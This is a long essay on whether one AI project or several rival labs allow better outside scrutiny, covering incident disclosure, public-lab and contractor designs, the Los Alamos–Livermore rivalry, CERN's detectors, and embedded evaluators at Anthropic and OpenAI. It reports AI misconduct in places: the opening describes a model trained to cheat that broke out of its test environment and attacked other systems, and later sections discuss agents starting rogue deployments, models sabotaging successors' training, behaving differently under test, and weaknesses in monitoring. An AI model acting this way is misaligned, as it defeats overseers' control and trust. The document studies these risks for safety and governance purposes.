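Anthropic also used OpenAI's disclosure in its own research. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks in which it could score well by cheating, then placed it in simulations that drew partly on the published details of the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. In the same simulations, several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is useful evidence about a possible cause of such incidents, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own products look good, so someone without that interest would need to repeat the experiment.

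### Secrecy, corner-cutting and silence

Trade secrecy limits inspection by rival labs' engineers, who would otherwise make the best inspectors. A lab has good reason to keep them away from its training methods, which is probably why the 2025 exercise covered only public models. Independent evaluators who work for several labs can partly avoid this problem. Irregular recognised that incidents at different companies had the same origin, and it could warn them without revealing anyone's secrets.

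But Irregular also knew about Google's incidents for weeks before the public did. A shared evaluator may warn its clients much sooner than it warns anyone else, and its contract determines how much it can disclose publicly. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but limited their analysis to the events of 7–13 July. The warning signs from earlier weeks were therefore outside the scope of the 91 pages they published.

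A legal duty to report incidents would deal with more of the problem. If every lab had to report the same kinds of incident by the same deadline, being candid would mostly stop putting a lab at a commercial disadvantage. The law would still need penalties large enough to matter to companies of this size, and a way to find incidents that a lab had not looked for.

Competition can also reward a lab for cutting corners, which leaves less time for anyone to check its work. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to these tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding cheating. Anthropic does not blame competition for this, but it is what one would expect from a company in a hurry. Yet the freeze also shows that a lab with strong competitors can stop part of its work for a month.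 After the July incidents Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat.

Few people would want to rely on such pauses. Anthropic doesn't seem to want to either, since it supports a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could reduce racing between western labs without merging them, for example by requiring labs to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. If the same checks slow every lab, no lab falls behind the others by taking them seriously. Such rules bind only the labs under the regulator's authority, so a Chinese competitor could still push American labs to hurry, much as it would push a single project that excluded China.

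Hadshar and Davidson admit that good regulation is hard in such a young field, and that it may fail to stop harmful racing. Having several labs could help the regulator a little by letting it compare them. If three labs need two months for a safety test and a fourth reports a clean result after a week, the regulator knows which lab to investigate first. However, a small supply of skilled inspectors would have to cover several companies.

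The labs may also prefer not to expose one another. A scandal at one company can bring new rules for all, and a company that publishes a rival's failures risks having the rival do the same. In 2026 several labs had similar incidents with the same contractor, so none was in a good position to accuse the others. In the 2025 exercise, each company knew while writing its report that the other was writing one too.

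Rival labs might all stay silent, which is a serious weakness in the argument from rivalry, but it doesn't favour a monopoly much. Any one of the labs could break the silence, and staff are harder to keep quiet when they can move to a rival. A single project can stay silent without other labs' cooperation. If the labs did all stay silent, outsiders would be about as badly informed as under a silent monopoly, but they would have more places to search.

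### Each project as another chance of disaster

The most difficult objection for supporters of several labs concerns the number of projects rather than their openness. Each project that builds a very powerful AI system risks making one that is dangerously misaligned. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that well-behaved systems elsewhere could not prevent, more projects mean more chances of disaster, even if none of them is racing.

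Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of producing such a system, independently of the others. With one project the risk is 5%. With three it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and with five it is about 23%. Three labs would together match the single project's 5% risk only if each reduced its own risk to about 1.7%. Outside scrutiny would therefore have to make each lab roughly three times as safe as the single project, which is a lot to expect.

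The figures are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that labs fail independently. If all the labs use similar methods and share an undiscovered flaw, they will tend to fail together, and three labs will be little more dangerous than one. But then their engineers are also likely to overlook that flaw in each other's work. So supporters of several labs can't easily assume both that rivals think differently enough to catch one another's mistakes and that they would make the same mistakes.

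Having several labs also need not mean having more dangerous systems. A single project would keep training new models, each with its own risk, and might train several at once, while a regulator could limit how many such models separate labs train. A regulator with this much control would centralise permission to go ahead, and someone might object that this centralises AI development in all but name. But several groups would still know how to build the systems, and their people could tell the regulator what was wrong with a competitor's application, which is an important advantage for outside scrutiny.

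More projects also mean more chances of success. One lab might find a reliable alignment method, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, and either could change what every other lab does. Events in the summer of 2026 modestly support this, since Anthropic learned something about its own tests from OpenAI's accident. But a working alignment method would be much more commercially valuable than an accident report, so the lab that found it might not want to share it.

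The weight of the objection depends on how likely one thinks a misaligned system is to cause a catastrophe, and whether others could contain it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept everything they write about scrutiny and still prefer one project. The answer may also change as models improve. When models entered outside systems in 2026, people could investigate the harm afterwards and other labs could learn from it. Once a single failure could be irreversible, scrutiny by a rival would help only if it found the problem before the system ran.

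## In-between designs: shared ownership with rival teams

Some designs keep several teams of builders but give governments or the public a share in owning or directing them. Outsiders could then rely on engineers who can recognise malpractice, and those engineers would have fewer trade secrets to keep from each other. This works only if teams with a common owner keep criticising each other. Nobody has tried it with frontier AI, but the United States has run two rival nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, and two rival teams of physicists share a particle accelerator at CERN.

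### A network of public labs

Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of non-profit labs across several democracies as a fallback in case regulation fails. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the labs. A multilateral organisation would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. The labs' only job would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs (systems that pursue harmful goals and that nobody controls). Bengio wants the labs' own AI to be more capable than any rogue AI, so they would have to work at the frontier.

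The labs would share their progress, so each would have people able to judge the others' work. Bengio expects a mix of collaboration and slight competition to speed up research, as he thinks it does in universities. He also sees sharing as a safeguard in case a lab loses control of its AI, because the rogue system would face several well-behaved ones that are at least as capable.

The public would see much less. Bengio wants the labs to keep their defensive methods and any advances in capability confidential, since criminals or a rogue AI could study whatever they published. The labs would share beneficial applications and some safety methods with the public. A university researcher would have to trust the labs to catch each other's failures.

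Sharing also carries a risk, because labs that build on each other's results can inherit the same mistake, and the systems meant to contain a rogue AI may then fail in the same way. Bengio warns that putting all the labs under one strong authority would recreate a single point of failure. An umbrella organisation that allocated the computing power could become that authority, whatever the labs' legal status.

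### Companies under contract

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would hire one or more companies to build it. The original Intelsat also bought its technology from competing firms. According to Forethought, members received contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if price and quality were competitive. Telephone companies and the general public each owned half of COMSAT, the American company that managed the system. Each group had six of the fifteen board seats, and the US president filled the other three.

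A project like this checks its contractors as a customer, so it can write access to records and staff into the contract without waiting for a new law. A company that lost the bid would have the skill and the motive to find fault with the winner. The contract also determines what anyone may publish, and a company hoping for renewal has reason to keep quiet about its client's mistakes as well as its own.

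The rivalry could also end quickly. If one company wins all the work and nobody else is allowed to train frontier models, the losers will soon lack the experience to criticise the winner's work. To prevent this, the project would have to keep at least two contractors building models at once.

### A safety project without a monopoly

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an AI Safety Project that would leave AI development to companies. Modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment, it would give leading researchers large computing resources and skilled engineers so they could work on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Governments could set it up jointly, but Ho and colleagues don't think it has to be an intergovernmental body.

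The project's scientists would study the companies' models, but the project would have no frontier model for the companies to study in return. Developers would have to agree to give access, and could refuse or set narrow terms. Ho and colleagues expect hard negotiations, since visiting researchers might copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs, or learn how to rebuild it. They suggest restricting membership and giving researchers only the access their work requires. For example, someone designing tests for dangerous behaviour may only need to query a model. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the weights, though an older, less sensitive model might be enough.

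This design is the most open of the four about publishing research. Ho and colleagues want the project to publicise safety insights for use in every country, while its members could own or license commercially valuable inventions. Internal reviewers might still hold back a finding that involved a company's secrets.

Ho and colleagues share the concern in the Chatham House essay that a separate institute would draw safety researchers away from the companies. They propose dual appointments or advisory roles for company researchers, which would keep expertise in both places. But a researcher paid by a company has a conflict of interest when reporting on it.

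### Shareholders and securities law

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership through the stock market. One or more companies would build AGI under the regulation of a host government, probably the United States, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Governments could bring about a single company by hindering its competitors or letting it buy them, and states might own only part of the resulting monopoly.

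The host government could put officials inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. Shareholders could have unequal voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others carry ten, and those for founders and other key parties carry a thousand. Most investors would have little power to change what the company did, but they would have a right to information, as in practice would everyone else.

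Under US law, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The statement describes the company's business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue if it is misleading about something material, roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Once its shares are trading, the company must publish annual and quarterly reports and promptly disclose certain events. Unlike voluntary safety reports, which a company can abandon when they become inconvenient, these filings are legally required for as long as the company remains listed.

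Such documents could cover safety as well as money. Suppose an AI company has promised to add costly safeguards, or to pause, once AI speeds up its own research past a certain point. If the company expects to reach that point soon, the effect on its business could be material, and it would probably have to tell investors. The risk of a lawsuit would also give its lawyers a reason to check the wording.

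This scrutiny has a narrow purpose. A company may not have to disclose a failed alignment experiment that matters a great deal to researchers if it would hardly affect the share price. Filings also report conclusions without the evidence other scientists would need to test them. SEC staff check whether the disclosure is adequate, but they don't examine the models.

Bostrom lists disclosure, added scrutiny and whistleblower provisions among the drawbacks of going public. The expense, about $100 million a year, is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. He is more concerned that filings would reveal sensitive information to competitors. His possible remedies include SEC waivers, listing a holding company while the AI company stays private, and listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise disclosure. Any of these could remove much of what outsiders would gain from this ownership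 model. However, Bostrom designed it mainly to spread ownership and protect property rights, and he still expects more transparency than in a project run by the security services.

If there were several companies, the same people might own them all. Bostrom points out that investors could protect themselves by buying shares in every plausible contender. Someone with equal stakes in all of them gains little when one takes customers from another, but loses if a scandal brings down the whole industry. Such owners may prefer that the labs not expose each other. But the effect has limits. Three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies, and many of those companies still compete fiercely.

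### Why the United States built a second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, was the only laboratory designing American nuclear weapons until 1952, when the government opened a second one at Livermore, California, to compete with it. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore was supposed to pursue deliberately different designs to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. The physicist Edward Teller and others also felt Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb.

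Barton Hacker, Livermore's own historian, writes in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (1993) that the Atomic Energy Commission gave in to intense pressure from Teller and his Air Force allies. It chose Livermore largely because the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence already had a site there and a group of young colleagues who had done well in a weapons test. The new laboratory opened with 123 people, no precise mission, and mainly a supporting role to Los Alamos. Its first designs produced such small explosions that some observers called them "fizzles".

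Livermore nevertheless had well over a thousand staff within two years, and its designs began to succeed in 1955. It became a real rival because it had money, and because Lawrence thought bright young people didn't need detailed goals. A second alignment team that had to defend every early failure to a project's board might not last long enough to succeed.

### How the two laboratories checked each other

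The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. In one case, Livermore had developed and begun testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that the idea was infeasible. A rival's review could also be wrong. Washington Monthly reports that Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and mistakenly concluded that it was unsafe.

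Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, told Washington Monthly that his best source on the faults of a big Livermore facility was Los Alamos, and vice versa. This is some of the best evidence that rivalry can survive under one owner and still help outsiders, and it comes from a very secretive field.

After the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the laboratories lost their decisive proof that a design worked and came to depend more on each other. Alignment researchers have a similar problem with failures that are too dangerous to provoke. The National Academies found that the two laboratories used different computer codes and models of how plutonium behaves. They tended to trust results that were similar and looked for the reason when results differed. Since 2008, each director has also been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to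 independently assess particular weapons. That team reports only to the director who asked, and no funding depends on its findings.

The privacy seems to matter. In an earlier design contest, each team criticised the other's warhead at a large meeting attended by defence officials. Both designs improved, but the laboratories resented the process for years. The National Academies recommended that rivals get a chance to answer technical criticism before the results go to officials. This would probably make the criticism franker, but outsiders would hear it later or not at all.

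Sandia, a third laboratory, makes the non-nuclear parts of the weapons and has no full counterpart. The National Academies found that Sandia's component reviews only occasionally included outside experts, and suggested that the lack of a counterpart might partly explain this. A visitor from Britain's atomic weapons establishment who hadn't worked on weapons systems once found a mathematical error in a safety system that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. An outsider doesn't always need a builder's experience to find a mistake, despite what the consultants of 1946 feared.

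The National Academies judged peer review at the laboratories healthy but design competition weak, because there had been no full competition since 1992. They recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different methods. The committee was not entirely detached, because its members held security clearances and had dealings with the laboratories.

Los Alamos and Livermore had separate directors, staff and technical cultures, but they shared an owner, a funding source and secrecy rules. For decades the University of California managed both, and both relied on the same Sandia groups for parts such as radar. The National Academies reported a concern that staff moves and official encouragement to share codes could weaken what independence they had. According to Washington Monthly, some members of a government task force privately wanted to merge the two, which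 would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore. The rivalry lasted partly because Congress supported it. Sybil Francis's thesis, *Warhead politics*, names that support as one of the forces that shaped the laboratories.

The weapons labs competed mainly for the right to design the next weapon, and this made warheads smaller as well as safer. An AI project that gave its next big training run to whichever team had the most capable model would recreate the race it was supposed to end.

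### Two detectors on one accelerator

ATLAS and CMS are separate experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, each with more than 3,000 physicists, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). They have similar research goals, so each can confirm or refute what the other finds. *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019) says the collider's experiments work mostly independently so that they can check each other's results, although they share information fairly openly.

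The CMS and ATLAS detectors are very different. CMS weighs 14,000 tons, twice as much as ATLAS, but is far smaller, and their magnets are arranged differently. A fault in one detector is therefore unlikely to appear in the other. According to *Twenty Years of Searching for the Higgs Boson* (2014), by early 2012 both experiments had narrowed the possible mass of the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, to nearly the same range. On 4 July that year, the leaders of both experiments presented their results at CERN.

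ATLAS and CMS share an accelerator and a host laboratory, but their members come from hundreds of institutes around the world, so no single manager controls all their careers. They also work in the open because CERN has a duty to publish. Both conditions would be hard to reproduce in a project that guards model weights.

*ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007), part of the plan for a later collider, considers whether two groups could check one experiment's results by separately analysing the same data. It concludes that this gives less independence than two experiments, and that particle physics has many examples of parallel analyses within one experiment failing to settle an important result. The physicists behind the plan wanted two detectors, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

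Having two experiments doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The 2020 review of replication includes a result that other physicists reproduced but that turned out to be wrong. Removing the profit motive also doesn't remove the pressure to hurry. Before the collider started, *Challenges for early discovery in ATLAS and CMS* (2007) predicted strong competition and pressure for early results, and warned against letting quality suffer.

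### Teams under one management

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AGI project give each alignment agenda its own team, because nobody yet knows which agenda will succeed. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

This is a sensible way to spread risk, but it provides little checking. Los Alamos and Livermore both designed complete nuclear explosives, and the National Academies count this overlap in expertise among the keys to their success. If only one team in a project studies interpretability, nobody else there may be able to tell whether its results are right. The project would need at least two teams on each important question, and its managers would be tempted to cut the second as wasteful.

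When separate teams share one management, the same people decide their budgets, computing time and promotions. A researcher who thinks the leadership's favourite method is unsafe risks more by saying so than a critic at another institution would. Regular meetings spread good ideas, but they can also spread untested assumptions. If the leadership merges two teams because one approach looks promising, it loses the people most likely to notice that the approach is failing.

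Sandia tried to build independence inside a single organisation. In the 1990s it relied on its New Mexico and California sites to review each other's work, and kept their weapons teams geographically and organisationally separate. But management had created this separation and could end it, and by 2015 the California site's work was part of one programme spread across both sites.

A single AI project could protect its rival teams better by giving them separate directors, funding fixed for several years, and a right to take disagreements to the member states. It would still have to choose what to duplicate. A second builder, like Livermore, would have the deepest knowledge, but would add another chance of producing a dangerous system. The project could instead copy ATLAS and CMS by training one model and giving two separate alignment institutes equal access to it. This would be cheaper and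 would not add another frontier model. But neither institute would have built such a model, so both might gradually fall behind the people they were checking, as the 1946 consultants expected inspectors to do. Lending them staff from the building team would help, but would make them somewhat less independent.

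## What auditors and evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators have a similar problem, because the more access they get to a lab's work, the better they understand it and the more they depend on the people who let them in. Frontier developers gave them much more access during 2026, mostly through private agreements that each company made separately, so the terms vary and the companies can change them.

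The older practice was to test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception and offensive hacking, among other things. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, explains why this isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught it.

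### Four companies in one pilot

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, tried in early 2026 to assess whole companies instead of single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

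METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones at the time, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which unpublished facts about itself METR could disclose. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement.

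A company could also withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before it approved such facts. If one of the four had disliked its private report and withdrawn, METR could have published a report on three companies, and readers would have had no reason to suspect a fourth had taken part.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It was slow to contest redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Avoiding comparisons gave up much of the benefit of having several labs, because METR was one of the very few outsiders that had seen inside four of them and could have told the public which was the most careful.

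METR stands by its findings and sees the pilot as a step towards an assessment that others could repeat. It wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Tougher terms in February might have meant fewer participants. One reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### What private access adds

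METR has also reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself, using material that the public doesn't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one review drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report.

The published reviews have included criticism. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage by AI, to be justified on balance. But in May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its main conclusion, that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a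 no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Anthropic's next report, in August, shows the value of private access more clearly. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

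The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. That view would have been hard to reach from the public report alone.

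Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the filing doesn't show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Leaders of other frontier AI companies soon called for embedded evaluators too.

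More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings. They also wanted evaluators to see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, talk to employees one to one, report directly to the board, and have funding that would continue even if their conclusions were unwelcome. The letter allows redactions, through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

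Anthropic introduced the first team of independent evaluators on 15 October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team is six METR staff who have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower publishing rights.

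The redaction right soon mattered, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

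METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

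METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about Anthropic's redactions, because METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic made any and whether the findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

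Investors find financial auditors' opinions useful even though most of the evidence stays private, because accountants broadly agree on how to read a set of books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI has no such agreement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

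METR's assessment illustrates her point. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it.

Anthropic's position is fairly reasonable. If the missing passages would have helped competitors speed up, publishing them could have worsened what METR was measuring. The open letter's exception for intellectual property might well cover them. But a rule that allows this much redaction still leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, however good it is.

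### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei in promising employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, these organizations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

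Apollo Research's agreement has the most detailed public terms of these. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment during training, testing and internal use. They will also check whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

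Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI considerable control over what its staff can reveal, but readers could at least use a reported refusal to decide what to investigate.

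METR's agreement is narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints, and read records of training, tests and monitoring. Since the run is the largest, OpenAI can't have picked it just because it had the fewest problems, but METR could miss problems in other runs.

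METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In an earlier one, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March.

Goodfire will use its own software to study the internals of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it does little for outside scrutiny because the findings go mainly to the developer. The fourth assessor is Transluce, whose chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed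 the open letter in September.

Safety researchers quickly complained that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone with a serious worry from continuing.

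OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He hopes they are a step towards it.

A narrow scope can be reasonable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, which requires a defined question. But it also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. An assessor who tests a list of claims can also miss a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about. Talking with staff and reading Slack messages are good ways to find such problems, but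 OpenAI's terms restrict these most.

### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for reasons that would apply even if METR could see everything. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that the same rule should apply to managers who control an auditor's career.

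METR's funding is another worry. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges trusts METR never to resell them, but points out that they are worth a great deal. METR also has indirect links to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers invest in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The funder once supported the organisation from which METR emerged, and it has also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the funder expected this money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

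Even if METR were perfectly independent, it would be small and easy to remove. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers.

METR says accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority. It relies on donations, has a public policy on conflicts of interest, and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need a lab's money to keep operating. Anthropic paid METR nothing for the November assessment, and METR used the free tokens mostly for data analysis.

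Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its November findings. Those findings count against the idea that friendship with Anthropic's staff would keep METR quiet, because METR told the public that Anthropic had understated something important. They do much less to answer the complaint about size, since two and a half full-time people can examine one question in eleven weeks but can't monitor a company. METR can also still be removed, and nobody has yet seen what a lab does when an embedded evaluator says that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

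The labs have their own reasons to be cautious about small evaluators. An evaluator with deep access to several labs would be an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

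### What law and pledges require

American states have started to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will also have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the act covers.

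These duties help outsiders because a company can't quietly drop them. But a published framework is the company's own description of its rules. Outsiders can compare it with the company's later disclosures and may notice a contradiction. These duties don't give them the right to inspect the training records.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so until then deep access will depend mostly on what companies agree to. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the law will leave much of what Gyges says about independence unaddressed.

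On 29 September 2026, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes hiring outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the companies are supposed to choose auditors a month before they know those standards.

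The Accord may also require little of labs, since a lab could apparently satisfy it without giving anyone employee-like access. Anthropic cites it as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's claim plausible, though he thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September.

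### An evaluator with one client

If one international project replaced the labs, evaluators would lose a useful source of evidence, because they could compare the project's new models only with its old ones. Using an index of test scores, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had accelerated to 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Either way, the other developers' results gave METR reason to treat the first figure with caution.

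METR's pilot shows that evaluators don't always publish such comparisons, but they can still use them privately to decide what to ask.

An evaluator with only one client would also have more to lose from a quarrel. If Anthropic ended its agreement with METR, METR could continue its work at OpenAI, but under a single project it would have no such alternative. METR already softened its approach to protect its relationships with four companies, and it would be more tempted to do so with only one. A treaty could reduce this pressure by letting several member states each appoint an evaluator, with a fixed term and a budget that the project's managers couldn't cut.

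On the other hand, skilled evaluators are scarce, and a single project would have the advantage of letting them work together, but only if it admitted them all. Six people from METR are now at Anthropic and six from Apollo are at OpenAI. All twelve could examine a single project, and some could repeat others' work to catch mistakes.

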